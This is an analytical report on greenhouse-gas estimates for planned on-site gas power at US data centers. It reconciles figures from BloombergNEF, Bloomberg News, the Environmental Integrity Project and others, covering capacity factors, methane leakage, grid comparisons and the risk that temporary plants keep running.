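Governments normally use a 100-year period in their emissions accounts, so comparisons with national totals should use it too. A 20-year period is more useful for assessing warming by the middle of the century. Two CO2e figures are comparable only if they use the same period.

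Actual leakage could be higher than 2.3%. A study in *Nature*, based on almost a million observations from aircraft, found that US oil and gas operations leaked about three times as much methane as official estimates, Gas Outlook reported. Robert Howarth, a Cornell University professor who has long argued that gas is worse for the climate than commonly assumed, called the result "worse than most of us have been saying". The 2.3% that Hausfather used is already well above official figures, so the threefold increase does not apply to it.

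There is little evidence that methane leakage is falling worldwide. The International Energy Agency's *No sign that global energy-related methane emissions fell in 2025* estimates that natural gas operations release 36 million tonnes of methane a year, out of 124 million tonnes from all fossil fuels. The agency did find progress in some countries.

A data center company can reduce its share of methane leakage by choosing its gas supplier. Power Magazine describes continuous methane sensors, aerial surveys and tracking systems that let producers document how much their gas leaks, so large technology companies can increasingly buy gas with lower emissions. They may soon be able to buy the environmental credit separately from the gas. Such a credit would lower a company's reported emissions, but it would reduce actual leakage only if the payment led a producer to make repairs. Neither option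 reduces methane slip, the gas that passes through an engine unburned.

### Irzak's estimate for 50 GW

Kann (2026) interviewed Olya Irzak about methane leaks upstream and at data centers in *Data centers' looming methane surge*, an episode of the energy podcast *Catalyst*. Irzak founded and runs Frost Methane Labs, which works on reducing methane emissions, and so has a commercial interest in the subject. Hausfather credits the episode with the estimate that 50 GW of new on-site gas power could cause 380 million tonnes of CO2e emissions over 18 months, including methane leaks.

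Emissions of about 253 million tonnes a year from 50 GW are equivalent to 5.1 million tonnes per gigawatt. BloombergNEF's estimate works out at 2.1 million tonnes per gigawatt. At that rate, the same 50 GW would emit about 105 million tonnes a year, so the two estimates differ by a factor of 2.4.

To test Irzak's figure, start with the most electricity that 50 GW could produce in a year and a half:

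50 GW × 8.76 × 1.5 = 657 TWh

The plants would generate 657 TWh if they ran at full output for 18 months. Dividing 380 million tonnes of CO2e by that figure gives 578 kg per MWh. No fleet runs at full output for that long, so the real rate must be higher. At a capacity factor of 60%, it would be about 964 kg per MWh.

Two sets of assumptions reproduce the estimate. If the methane figure uses a 100-year period, the planned mix averages about 680 kg, and the plants would have to run at 85% of capacity. If it uses a 20-year period, the mix averages about 990 kg, and the plants would have to run at 58%, very close to the industry average. This calculation can't show which assumptions Irzak made, but neither set is absurd.

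The estimate is therefore possible but on the high side for a 100-year comparison. A site with spare generators would be unlikely to average 85% of its installed capacity. Enverus estimates that sites using engines or fuel cells can be reliable with as little as 10% more capacity than they need, while large turbines require about 50% more. Even with only 10% extra, a site running at its full planned load around the clock would average 91%, and data centers rarely draw their full planned load.

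### Whether BloombergNEF counts upstream methane

BloombergNEF gives its US total of 345 million tonnes in CO2e, which normally means that the total includes some gas other than carbon dioxide. BloombergNEF does not state in its executive summary whether the total includes upstream methane, or over what period it compares the gases' warming effects. A plant's own exhaust contains small amounts of methane and nitrous oxide, so the total could correctly be given in CO2e even if it left out all leaks from wells and pipelines.

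A 165 GW fleet with Hausfather's mix would emit 345 million tonnes if it ran at about 48% of capacity, counting only carbon dioxide, or at 35%, counting methane as well. Data centers run around the clock, so 48% is more plausible, which is some evidence that BloombergNEF left out most of the methane.

BloombergNEF's figure for added emissions suggests instead that its estimate includes methane. Of the 345 million tonnes, 152 million are extra compared with grid power, so the same electricity from the grid would cause 193 million tonnes. On-site gas therefore emits 79% more than the grid in BloombergNEF's estimate, which is near the top of Hausfather's range with methane and above the whole range without it. But BloombergNEF could have reached 79% without counting methane if it compared on-site gas with a cleaner future grid, so this evidence is weak too.

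If BloombergNEF left out methane, adding it would raise the total by about a third on the 100-year scale and nearly double it on the 20-year scale.

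## How the 345 million tonnes a year is estimated

A gas plant's capacity and capacity factor determine how much electricity it generates in a year, and its emission rate converts that electricity into tonnes of CO2e:

emissions per year = capacity × 8,760 hours × capacity factor × emission rate

For example, one gigawatt (1,000 MW) of plants running at 60% of capacity and emitting half a tonne per MWh would produce:

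1,000 MW × 8,760 hours × 0.60 × 0.5 tonnes per MWh ≈ 2.6 million tonnes a year

BloombergNEF's estimate works out to 2.1 million tonnes per gigawatt a year, so the plants it covers must run less than the ones in this example or emit less per MWh. Across 165 GW, the difference comes to almost 90 million tonnes a year.

Anyone making such an estimate has to count the plants and choose a capacity factor and an emission rate. For 165 GW of plants like the ones in this example, raising the capacity factor by ten percentage points adds about 72 million tonnes a year, and raising the emission rate by 100 kg per MWh adds about 87 million.

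### What BloombergNEF probably assumed

BloombergNEF presents the 345 million tonnes as a headline figure, without a capacity factor or emission rate beside it. Dividing the total by the most electricity that 165 GW could generate gives the product of the two:

345 million tonnes ÷ (165 GW × 8,760 hours) ≈ 239 kg per MWh

No gas plant emits little enough per MWh for the fleet to run at full capacity and produce only 345 million tonnes a year. A very efficient combined-cycle plant emits about 334 kg per MWh, so even a fleet made up entirely of such plants would have to run at no more than 71% of capacity to match that total. A less efficient fleet would have to run even less.

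The table shows some combinations that produce 345 million tonnes. They are inferences from the total, not figures from BloombergNEF.

| Emission rate (kg per MWh) | Type of fleet | Capacity factor | Electricity per year | Implied grid emission rate (kg per MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | mostly combined-cycle plants and fuel cells | 60% | 860 TWh | 220 |
| 500 | the planned mix, carbon dioxide only | 48% | 690 TWh | 280 |
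| 600 | mostly simple-cycle turbines | 40% | 575 TWh | 340 |
| 680 | the planned mix, with methane over 100 years | 35% | 510 TWh | 380 |

The top row combines the industry average of 60% with emissions of 400 kg per MWh, but few developers are buying machines that emit so little. The planned mix, as Hausfather describes it, averages about 500 kg per MWh before counting methane.

The last column gives another reason to doubt the top row. It shows the grid's implied emission rate, which is the 193 million tonnes that the same electricity would cause if it came from the grid, divided by the amount of electricity. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions of United States Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026) puts the current national average at 369 kg of carbon dioxide per MWh. BloombergNEF's estimate is for 2035, according to Newsroom America, and the grid may be cleaner by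 then. It would have to be 40% cleaner than today to match the top row, about a quarter cleaner to match the 500 kg row, and less than a tenth cleaner to match the 600 kg row. An emission rate of 500 to 600 kg and a capacity factor of 40% to 48% therefore seem the most likely assumptions, unless BloombergNEF counted methane.

That is a low capacity factor for plants whose customers need power day and night. Spare generators could explain it. If a site installs 50% more capacity than it needs, as Enverus expects for large turbines, and its servers draw 72% of their planned load on average, its plants would run at 48% of capacity. With the same server load but only 10% spare capacity, which Enverus considers enough for engines and fuel cells, the plants would run at about 65%. The 72% is illustrative, but developers are mostly buying small machines, so the true capacity factor could well be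 above 48%.

If 165 GW of gas plants ran at 65% of capacity and emitted 500 kg per MWh, they would emit about 470 million tonnes a year. So if developers built every plant, emissions would probably be higher than BloombergNEF's estimate. They might not be, mainly because some sites will eventually connect to the grid and could keep their gas plants as backup.

### Which plants the total covers

The 345 million tonnes is for the 165 GW that BloombergNEF counted, but some press coverage makes it look as if it is for 115 GW. Newsroom America's summary of the *MIT Technology Review* article gives 115 GW as the planned US capacity and, a few paragraphs later, 345 million tonnes as the emissions if all planned US plants proceed. Dividing the second figure by the first gives 3 million tonnes per gigawatt. The mistake is easy to miss because plants emitting 500 kg per MWh would emit that much if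 they ran at 68% of capacity.

Le Fil IA's *Les centres de données se dotent de leurs propres centrales au gaz* (2026), an AI-generated French summary of the same article, attributes the 115 GW to Cleanview, but the emissions figure comes from BloombergNEF. EconoTimes reported that the US capacity in the same BloombergNEF research is 165 GW.

It is less certain that the total includes all 165 GW. In July, BloombergNEF could match only 56% of the capacity on its list to a target date, and an estimate for 2035 might leave out the undated plants. If it did, and the share was still 56% in November, the total would cover only about 92 GW. To emit 345 million tonnes a year at 500 kg per MWh, those plants would have to run at 85% of capacity, which is high but possible for plants supplying data centers. But BloombergNEF describes the total as what the plants would emit "if all announced projects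 are built", which suggests that it included the undated plants.

### Other estimates

In August, Day and Chediak estimated 318 million tonnes a year for Bloomberg News, using an earlier version of the same list and assuming that 126 GW of plants would run at 60% of capacity. At full output all year, those plants would emit about 530 million tonnes.

By November the capacity on the list had grown 31% to 165 GW, but BloombergNEF's emissions estimate was only 8% above Day and Chediak's. Day and Chediak's method would give about 416 million tonnes for 165 GW, so BloombergNEF must have used a lower capacity factor, a lower emission rate or both. Day and Chediak's headline figure, a 20% rise in US power sector emissions, is twice BloombergNEF's 10% mainly because it counts total emissions, while BloombergNEF's counts only added emissions.

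The Environmental Integrity Project published a much larger estimate in July, in *The Power Behind AI* (Bird, Bernhardt and colleagues, 2026). The report estimates that 74 planned gas plants with a combined capacity of 143 GW could emit 662 million tons of greenhouse gases a year.

These are almost certainly short tons (2,000 pounds, or 0.907 metric tonnes). US air permits normally use short tons, and the report's formula for other pollutants divides pounds by 2,000. The total is therefore about 601 million metric tonnes. Enerdata's *Research identifies 74 US gas-fired projects (143 GW) aimed to power data* gives the figure as "662 Mt", meaning million metric tonnes, which overstates it by 10%.

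Where a plant had permit documents, Bird and colleagues used the emissions stated in them. Another 43 projects had no permit application by the end of April, so they calculated those emissions themselves. They assumed that the plants would run at full output for all 8,760 hours of the year and would use simple-cycle turbines unless the developer had said otherwise. For the largest, the 9.2 GW Portsmouth Powered Land Project in Ohio, the calculation is roughly:

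9,200 MW × 8,760 hours × 0.66 short tons per MWh ≈ 53 million short tons a year

That is more than the roughly 48 million short tons New York City emitted in 2024. The rate of 0.66 short tons per MWh is about 600 kg, somewhat above Hausfather's 560 kg for simple-cycle turbines and well above the average for the planned mix. These 43 projects make up 58% of the report's total, so the choice of default has a large effect on that total. Bird and colleagues checked their method against the permits of similar plants and found comparable results.

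Bird and colleagues' estimate nearly agrees with Day and Chediak's when both assume full output, despite the large apparent gap between them. Each is then about 4.2 million tonnes per gigawatt. Starting from 318 million tonnes, raising the capacity factor from 60% to 100% adds 212 million, and the extra 17 GW on the Environmental Integrity Project's list adds 71 million, for a total of 601 million. The match is partly luck, because Bird and colleagues used a high emission rate for many plants without permits, while some of the permits they relied on have quite low totals.

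WIRED made a narrower estimate in April by adding up the emissions listed in air permits for gas projects at 11 data center campuses. The total was more than 129 million tons a year, according to Tech Newsday's *AI data centre boom drives surge in U.S. gas-powered infrastructure* (2026). PC Gamer's *Gas power projects for just 11 US data center campuses could emit* reports that this is more than Morocco emitted in 2024.

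Tech Newsday's figures are probably in short tons too, although it calls them tonnes. It gives more than 6.4 million for xAI's campus in Mississippi, and Bird and colleagues list the same plant at 6.41 million short tons. WIRED's total would then be about 117 million metric tonnes. Tech Newsday doesn't give the combined capacity of the 11 campuses, so their average per gigawatt is unknown. The 1.24 GW Mississippi plant comes to 4.7 million metric tonnes per gigawatt.

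AFP's story on private gas plants, which Hürriyet Daily News also published, reported that emissions from the 97 GW on Cleanview's August list would "easily top" 200 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, even with very conservative assumptions. An annual total of 200 million tonnes would be 2.1 million tonnes per gigawatt, the same as BloombergNEF's figure.

| Estimate (2026) | Plants covered | Million tonnes a year | Million tonnes per GW | Main assumption |
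|---|---|---|---|---|
| BloombergNEF, November | 165 GW | 345 | 2.1 | probably a capacity factor below 50% |
| AFP in Hürriyet Daily News, August | 97 GW | over 200 | over 2.1 | "very conservative" |
| Day and Chediak, August | 126 GW | 318 | 2.5 | capacity factor of 60% |
| Day and Chediak, August | 126 GW | 530 | 4.2 | full output all year |
| Bird and colleagues, July | 143 GW | 601 | 4.2 | permit maximums, or full output where there is no permit |
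| WIRED, in Tech Newsday, April | 11 campuses | about 117 | unknown | permit maximums |

The figure of 530 million tonnes is calculated from Day and Chediak's 60% case, and the totals from Bird and colleagues and WIRED are converted from short tons.

Similar generators running for different amounts of time can account for almost all the differences between the estimates in emissions per gigawatt. At the 480 kg per MWh implied by Day and Chediak's figures, BloombergNEF's total corresponds to a capacity factor of 50%, and Bird and colleagues' total corresponds to 100%.

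### Potential to emit

WIRED's total and much of the Environmental Integrity Project's consist of what US law calls potential to emit. This is the most a plant could emit in a year if its equipment ran at the maximum allowable capacity with the required pollution controls. Regulators use it to decide which rules a plant must follow, not to predict its actual emissions.

Permit totals are usually higher than actual emissions because a plant rarely runs all of its equipment at full output all year. Developers also have good reason to request a higher limit than they expect to need, since exceeding it is illegal. Spare generators widen the gap at on-site plants, because the permit may count every machine at full output, including those there only to take over when another fails. An off-grid site could never run them all at once for a whole year, because the servers couldn't use that much electricity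 and the site couldn't send the surplus elsewhere.

Regulatory filings put the combined emissions of the plants for Amazon and Microsoft in West Texas as high as 45 million tonnes of CO2e a year, according to Day and Chediak. At BloombergNEF's average rate, the plants, which total roughly 10 GW, would emit only 21 million tonnes.

According to Tech Newsday, industry representatives make the same point about permits in general, while some researchers reply that data centers need steadier power than the grid's other customers, so their plants could come closer to the permitted level. Steady demand could easily push on-site plants above the 60% industry average, but spare generators would still keep their average output below full capacity.

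A permit's emissions figure can also be based on much less than a project's full output. Bird and colleagues list emissions of about 515,000 short tons a year for PowerConneX I and II, a 336 MW project in Ohio. At full output, that would be only 159 kg per MWh, less than half the rate of a very efficient combined-cycle plant. The permit figure must either be based on the generators running less than half the time or cover only some of them.

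Permits can understate a whole campus's emissions, because developers may apply for one construction phase at a time. Bird and colleagues estimate 29 million short tons a year for a 5 GW Chevron data center project in Texas. The permit that WIRED reviewed for a Chevron-backed plant in the state, which Microsoft was considering as a supplier, lists just over 11.5 million. If this is the same project, the permit probably covers less than half of its eventual capacity. Some developers also apply for less demanding permits meant for smaller polluters, and some plants exceed their limits once running.

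Most of the capacity on the Environmental Integrity Project's list was still far from operating. Projects with a final permit accounted for 134 million of the 662 million short tons, and only four of the plants were under construction at the end of April.

The report leaves out emissions from the pipelines and processing plants that would supply the gas, and most of the permits leave out the diesel backup generators at the data centers. Even so, the estimate is probably too high on a 100-year basis, because it assumes the plants run at full capacity. Adding methane would raise the total by about a third, but running the plants at 60% of capacity would cut it by 40%.

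### The comparison with 72.8 million cars

One comparison equates BloombergNEF's 345 million tonnes with the annual emissions of 72.8 million fossil-fuel cars. Its origin is unclear, and it is not among the headline figures at the front of the BloombergNEF report. It works out at about 4.7 tonnes per car:

345 million tonnes ÷ 72.8 million cars ≈ 4.74 tonnes per car

This is close to the official US figure. EPA's *Greenhouse Gas Emissions from a Typical Passenger Vehicle* gives about 4.6 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, at which 345 million tonnes would equal 75 million cars. An older fact sheet from the EPA (2016) gives 4.7 tonnes and shows the calculation. It assumes that the average car travels 11,400 miles a year at 21.6 miles per gallon, and that each gallon of gasoline produces 8.887 kg of carbon dioxide:

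11,400 miles ÷ 21.6 miles per gallon × 8.887 kg per gallon ≈ 4,690 kg

The comparison may nevertheless contain a mistake, because other recent reports appear to use a lower figure of about 4.3 tonnes per car. The AFP story in Hürriyet Daily News equates 200 million tonnes with more than 46 million cars, and Bird and colleagues equate their total, once converted to metric tonnes, with 140 million cars. Werner (2026), in *Analysis Shows All Those Data Centers Under Construction Will Output As Much*, equates 101.5 million tons with 24 million cars, or 4.2 tons per car.

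At 4.3 tonnes per car, 345 million tonnes would equal about 80 million cars. But if someone treated the 345 million as short tons, the answer would be 72.8 million:

345 million × 0.907 ÷ 4.3 ≈ 72.8 million cars

People often make such conversions with the EPA's *Greenhouse Gas Equivalencies Calculator*, where it would be easy to choose the wrong unit. The match could be a coincidence, since a figure of 4.74 tonnes per car gives the same answer without any mistake. If the wrong unit was used, the number of cars is about 9% too low, which hardly changes the overall impression.

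More importantly, the EPA's per-car figure used in the comparison counts only carbon dioxide from the tailpipe, not emissions from making the car or producing and refining its fuel. If BloombergNEF left out methane leaks from gas wells and pipelines, the comparison at least consistently excludes emissions from fuel production. If it included them, the comparison somewhat overstates the gas plants' emissions relative to those of cars.

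The comparison to 72.8 million cars is also based on the total emissions of all the announced plants. At 4.6 tonnes per car, the 152 million tonnes of added emissions would equal those of only 33 million cars. If developers build about 50 GW, total emissions would equal those of about 22 million cars. The plants operating in November emit about as much as 2 million cars.

### Emissions from today's largest data centers

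BloombergNEF's total for the planned plants is about 12 times the emissions from powering the 400 largest US data centers, which a Harvard University study from November 2026 estimated at 28.3 million tons of carbon dioxide in one year. That is more than Denmark emitted, according to *Study Estimates Magnitude of U.S. Data Centre Pollution as Climate Talks Unveil* (2026), an Associated Press story in The Energy Mix. The Harvard study covers a period before the AI boom had really taken off.

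The multiple depends heavily on the estimate of today's emissions. In what appears to be an earlier version of the Harvard study, Guidi and colleagues estimated that 403 data centers were responsible for more than 52 million tons of emissions between May 2024 and April 2025. BloombergNEF's total is less than seven times that.

It isn't clear why the later figure is so much lower for almost the same number of sites. The earlier version estimated the carbon intensity of the data centers' electricity at about 560 kg per MWh, 52% above the national average. If electricity use were unchanged, the later total would work out to only about 305 kg per MWh, well below the average. The researchers therefore probably lowered their estimates of both electricity use and emissions per MWh.

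On-site gas could emit more than the Harvard researchers attributed to the 400 largest data centers, even if most of the announced plants are never built. At BloombergNEF's average rate, the 20.7 GW already operating or under construction would emit about 43 million tonnes a year, roughly one and a half times the Harvard figure.

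## Extra emissions compared with grid power, now and over the plants' lives

The US plants would emit a total of 345 million tonnes a year, about 23% of what the US power sector emitted in 2025. BloombergNEF's figure of 10% is lower because it covers only the emissions beyond what the grid would have produced to supply the same data centers.

The added emissions could reach 152 million tonnes a year by 2035, more than the Netherlands emits, according to the summary of the *MIT Technology Review* article by Newsroom America. The power sector's 2025 total comes from EIA's *U.S. Energy-Related Carbon Dioxide Emissions, 2025* (2026), the annual count by the US Energy Information Administration, so:

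152 ÷ 1,485 ≈ 10.2%

The BloombergNEF report's executive summary gives the 10% but not the 152 million tonnes it is based on. But the 10% comes directly after a statement that on-site gas is dirtier than grid power, so the match between the two figures is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

### The grid electricity behind the comparison

Dividing the 193 million tonnes that the same electricity would cause on the grid by an emission rate for the grid shows how much electricity BloombergNEF had in mind. At the national average of 369 kg per MWh that Guidi and colleagues give:

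193 million tonnes ÷ 0.369 tonnes per MWh ≈ 523 TWh

The on-site plants would then emit 345 million tonnes to generate 523 TWh, or 660 kg per MWh. At that output, 165 GW of plants would run at 36% of capacity.

Those results don't match the emissions of the machines developers are buying. Even a small simple-cycle turbine emits only about 560 kg of carbon dioxide per MWh. Counting methane would raise that figure, but it would also raise the grid's average to roughly 420 kg. On-site gas would then have to emit 750 kg per MWh to match BloombergNEF's estimate, slightly more than Hausfather found even for reciprocating engines. BloombergNEF therefore probably compared the plants with a cleaner grid than today's.

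Forecasts differ on how much cleaner the grid will be in 2035. The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects US power emissions to fall by 1.4% a year from 2026 to 2030. If that continued to 2035 while data centers alone raised electricity generation by about 7%, the grid's average emissions would fall to about 300 kg per MWh. With the same growth in generation, projections by the research firm Rhodium Group imply 250 to 290 kg.

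| Grid average (kg per MWh) | Electricity from the on-site plants | On-site emission rate (kg per MWh) | Capacity factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 369, about today's | 523 TWh | 660 | 36% |
| 300 | 643 TWh | 540 | 45% |
| 250 | 772 TWh | 450 | 53% |

The lower two rows are close to the earlier estimate of 500 kg of carbon dioxide per MWh for the planned mix of machines. That estimate corresponds to 690 TWh a year and a grid average of 280 kg per MWh.

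The added emissions depend heavily on which grid the plants are compared with. Compared with today's average grid, they would add about 90 million tonnes a year, or 6% of the power sector's 2025 emissions. BloombergNEF seems to have calculated its 10% by comparing the plants with the 2035 grid and dividing the difference by 2025 emissions. Rhodium projects that the power sector will emit 1,024 to 1,160 million tonnes in 2035, and 152 million tonnes would be 13% to 15% of that.

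The figure of 152 million tonnes also depends on two doubtful assumptions about what would happen without the gas plants. It assumes that developers would build the same data centers at the same time with grid power, and that the grid would supply them at its average emission rate.

### If the data centers would not otherwise exist

If a developer can't get a grid connection and would drop the project without a gas plant, all of the plant's emissions are extra, because the data center would not otherwise have used grid power. If that were true of all 165 GW, the plants would add the full 345 million tonnes, or 23% of the sector's 2025 emissions. They would add about 250 million tonnes if it were true of half.

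BloombergNEF's own forecast suggests that the grid could not supply many of these data centers. According to Canary Media's *Data center demand is soaring, and off-grid gas won't fix the problem*, BloombergNEF's analysts expect US data centers to need more power in 2035 than the grid can accommodate, and the 48 GW of on-site gas discussed earlier would fill the gap. BloombergNEF's method would count only 44 million of those plants' 100 million tonnes a year as added emissions, on the assumption that the grid could have supplied the power instead. But the forecast includes these plants because the grid is not expected to have enough capacity.

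Policy could speed up grid connections. BloombergNEF's report is about getting data centers onto the grid faster, and grid power is the right comparison for that purpose because it shows the emissions a faster connection would avoid. The comparison is less suitable for estimating how the gas boom will affect emissions if connections stay slow.

The extra emissions depend on whether the data center would have been delayed without on-site gas, as well as whether it would have been cancelled. A one-gigawatt plant that runs for five years until a grid connection arrives would emit about 10 million tonnes. That is under 5 million tonnes more than if the data center had used the grid from the first day, but all 10 million tonnes are extra if it would otherwise have waited five years to open.

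On the other hand, if one site falls through, AI companies may rent servers in another state or country, and the emissions there would have to be subtracted from the total. In a country like India, where coal still dominates, a data center on the grid could even emit more than one with its own gas plant, an exception that Le Fil IA also notes. Nobody has published a good estimate of how much demand would move, so 345 million tonnes is best treated as close to an upper limit.

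### Which power plants would serve the extra demand

A grid's average emission rate is its total emissions divided by the total electricity it supplies. Its marginal emission rate is how much its emissions change when it supplies one more MWh. The two can be very different because grid operators generally run the cheapest plants first. Wind, solar and nuclear plants cost little to run, so they are usually already producing as much as they can. When a new data center switches on, the extra electricity mostly comes from gas or coal plants with spare capacity.

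The difference between coal and gas is large. In 2025, US coal plants generated 85 TWh more than the year before and emitted 78 million tonnes more, according to EIA, while gas plants generated 64 TWh less and emitted 23 million tonnes less. That works out at:

coal: 78 million tonnes ÷ 85 TWh ≈ 918 kg per MWh

gas: 23 million tonnes ÷ 64 TWh ≈ 359 kg per MWh

An on-site fleet emitting 500 kg of carbon dioxide per MWh emits 141 kg more than the grid's gas plants and 418 kg less than its coal plants. If a quarter of the extra grid electricity came from coal and the rest from gas, on-site gas and grid power would emit about the same amount of carbon dioxide. Counting methane would probably raise this break-even share of coal, because on-site engines leak more methane than the grid's plants.

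Over several years, new demand also changes which plants companies build and close, so a marginal rate for one evening isn't much use for 2035. Estimating the longer-term effect requires a model of the whole power system. Carter, King and colleagues (2026) published such an estimate for Rhodium Group in *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers*. In their baseline, data centers use the equivalent of 10% of US generation in 2030 and 12% in 2035. They compared this with a version in which those shares rise to 14% and 18%, and ran both under three sets of assumptions about clean technology costs and fossil fuel prices.

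Through 2030, the extra demand hardly changes which power plants companies build, because turbine orders are backed up, grid connections are slow, and most of the new plants due by then will open regardless of data center demand. Existing coal and gas plants therefore run more, meeting 55% to 85% of the extra demand. This raises power sector emissions in 2030 from 1,104–1,164 million tonnes to 1,235–1,274 million.

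If all other electricity use stays the same, raising data centers' share from 10% to 14% requires about 5% more generation but increases emissions by roughly 10% to 12%. The extra electricity therefore emits at least twice as much carbon dioxide per MWh as the average. That is roughly 500 to 650 kg per MWh, as much as the planned on-site plants or more. These rates are rough calculations from Rhodium's rounded percentages, and the true range could be wider. Still, they suggest that in the next few years, connecting a data center to the grid may save little or no carbon dioxide compared with on-site gas.

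By 2035 there is time to build new plants, and which ones get built depends on their cost. If clean technology gets cheaper quickly and fossil fuels are relatively expensive, the extra demand more than doubles solar additions, and generating about 7% more electricity raises the sector's emissions by 6%. If gas is very cheap and clean technology improves slowly, companies mostly build gas plants, and the same increase in electricity raises emissions by 13%. That implies roughly 180 kg per extra MWh with cheap clean power and 430 kg with cheap gas.

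The table applies these rates to on-site plants that emit 500 kg per MWh and generate 690 TWh a year.

| What would happen without on-site gas | Emissions avoided (kg per MWh) | Added by on-site gas (kg per MWh) | Added by all 165 GW (million tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No data center | 0 | 500 | 345 |
| Grid in 2035, cheap clean power | 180 | 320 | 220 |
| Grid in 2035, average rate implied by BloombergNEF | 280 | 220 | 152 |
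| Grid at today's average | 369 | 131 | 90 |
| Grid in 2035, cheap gas | 430 | 70 | 50 |
| Grid in 2030, mostly existing plants | 500 to 650 | 0 to −150 | not meaningful |

The 2030 row has no total because developers can't build the whole pipeline by then, and existing power plants couldn't meet that much demand. The 2035 totals extrapolate from Rhodium's results, since 690 TWh is about twice the extra demand that Carter and colleagues modeled. A larger increase in demand would probably make the grid rely more on fossil fuels.

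BloombergNEF's estimate of 152 million tonnes is near the middle of the 2035 range. It is reasonable for plants that replace grid power, but the true figure could easily be a third of that or 50% higher.

Utilities' current plans look more like the cheap-gas case. After Meta expanded its plans for a data center in Louisiana, the local utility increased its planned gas plants from three to 10, according to Newsroom America. In August 2026 PJM, the largest US grid operator, let 715 proposed power projects into its connection queue. They total more than 200 GW, nearly half of it gas. Kevin Kircher, an energy modeler at Purdue University, calculated that building them all would raise the fossil-fuel share on PJM's grid from 61% to 67%. The share can rise even though gas is less than half of the new capacity, because a gas plant can run for many more hours than a wind or solar farm. Some regions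 also let data centers connect sooner if they pay for new generation, which BloombergNEF notes can mean another gas plant in the US.

If a utility would otherwise build a new combined-cycle plant for the data center, on-site gas adds about as much carbon dioxide as it does compared with today's average grid, because such a plant emits 350 to 380 kg per MWh, close to the grid average. The extra emissions in that case arise because small on-site machines are less efficient than the combined-cycle plant.

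In its 2025 outlook for the world's energy system, BloombergNEF similarly expected fossil fuels to supply 64% of the additional electricity for data centers, Latitude Media reported. Most of the additional coal capacity, and a third of the additional gas, would come from old plants that closed later than planned or not at all.

There are also reasons to expect a cleaner grid. BloombergNEF's *US Clean Power Rises With Data Centers* (2026) forecasts record additions of solar, wind and storage, partly because of data centers. Carter and colleagues note that most of the largest data center companies have promised to buy clean electricity. Corporate buyers of all kinds contracted for around 130 GW of it between 2014 and 2025. If a company would have paid for a new solar farm to match its grid use but builds a gas plant instead, nearly all of the gas plant's emissions are extra. That holds only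 if the solar farm depended on the company's money and the company drops it along with the grid connection.

All of these comparisons leave out the effect of on-site plants on gas prices. By a rough calculation from EIA's figures, plants emitting 345 million tonnes a year would burn around half as much gas as the grid's gas plants burn now. Matthias Fripp of Energy Innovation, a think tank, told *MIT Technology Review* that greater demand could raise gas prices. More expensive gas would lead grid operators to run coal plants more. Gas generation fell by 64 TWh in 2025, and if that much generation moved from gas to coal, emissions would rise by about 36 million tonnes. A data center powered by the grid's gas plants would also raise gas prices, but by less, because large grid plants need less fuel for the same electricity.

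### Whether temporary plants keep running

Annual figures don't show how long the plants will last. BloombergNEF says the risk of lock-in, in which fossil-fuel plants keep running after their original purpose has passed, is more important than the 10%. Many developers call their plants a bridge, meaning a temporary source of power until the site gets a grid connection, but there is disagreement about what will happen to the plants after that.

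The argument for lock-in starts with sunk cost. A developer who is choosing between a gas plant and the grid has to consider the price of the plant. Once the plant exists, that money is gone, and the owner compares only the cost of fuel and maintenance with the price of grid power. Suppose gas costs $4 per million Btu, maintenance costs $10 per MWh and grid power costs $70 per MWh. A plant emitting 500 kg per MWh needs about 9.4 million Btu, so running it costs:

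9.4 × $4 + $10 ≈ $48 per MWh

The owner saves $22 on every MWh by leaving the plant on, even if building it was a worse deal than buying grid power. Long contracts can strengthen this incentive. Lenders usually want a long contract before they finance a plant, and a data center company that has promised to pay for 15 years of power has little reason to stop using the plant after five.

This saving depends on cheap gas and, with the same illustrative prices, disappears if gas rises to about $6.40. US gas prices rose in 2025, and early in 2026 forecasters expected them to stay flat that year and surge again in 2027, according to e-mc2.gr's *US leads record global surge in gas-fired power driven by AI demands*, a republished news report. The gas boom may itself push prices up. Sites in West Texas, close to the wells, are likely to keep cheap fuel the longest.

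Another reason to keep a gas plant is that data centers need backup power in case the grid fails, and an existing plant can replace diesel generators. Grid operators may also connect a data center sooner if it agrees to use less grid power when demand is high, which it can easily do by running its gas plant.

But a plant can stay on site without running all year. Brendan Pierpont, also of Energy Innovation, told *MIT Technology Review* that on-site gas is often a very expensive way to cover a gap of five to seven years, after which the plant becomes a backup. If all 165 GW ran at 5% of capacity, a little over 400 hours a year, they would emit about 36 million tonnes a year, a tenth of BloombergNEF's total. The plants' value as backup therefore explains why they will stay on site, but it doesn't show that their emissions will stay high.

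Owners have reasons not to run these generators constantly. Hausfather points out that inefficient generators are an expensive way to produce power around the clock, and that off-grid sites have to pay for spare ones. Some generators are also easy to move, so an owner with a grid connection could sell trailer-mounted turbines to another developer who needs power quickly, though the emissions would then move to the new site.

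Electricity is a small expense for an AI data center, which weakens the cost argument. If on-site power cost $20 more per MWh than grid power, a one-gigawatt site would spend about $175 million more a year by staying on gas. That would be less than 2% of annual revenue if the site brought in $10 billion, a round number assumed for illustration, and a company might well pay it to avoid disruption. The company might also use the new grid connection to expand the campus and keep the gas plant running for the original servers.

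This question is still open because almost no large on-site plant has run long enough to reach the end of its supposedly temporary period. Both sides are predicting what owners will do. The outcome will most likely be mixed. Simple-cycle turbines at sites with good grid connections will probably become backups, while efficient plants near cheap gas will keep running. Developers that never get a grid connection will have to keep running their plants. Permits or connection agreements that limit running hours once grid power arrives could make a large difference.

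Connecting the plants to the grid would help reduce emissions even if they stayed in use. Hausfather notes that gas plants on the grid can run less when cheap wind and solar power is available. An off-grid plant can't do this unless the site has its own renewables.

### Five years of operation or thirty

At BloombergNEF's rate of 345 million tonnes a year, the whole US pipeline would emit about 1.7 billion tonnes in five years and 10.4 billion in 30. The table also covers the roughly 50 GW that developers seem more likely to build, and the case where the plants move to standby.

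| How long the plants run | All 165 GW (billion tonnes) | 50 GW (billion tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years, then closed | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| 5 years, then 25 years on standby at 5% of capacity | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| 30 years without change | 10.4 | 3.1 |

How long the plants run could matter more for the climate than how much capacity developers build. Fifty gigawatts of plants running for 30 years would emit more than all 165 GW would if they went to standby after five years.

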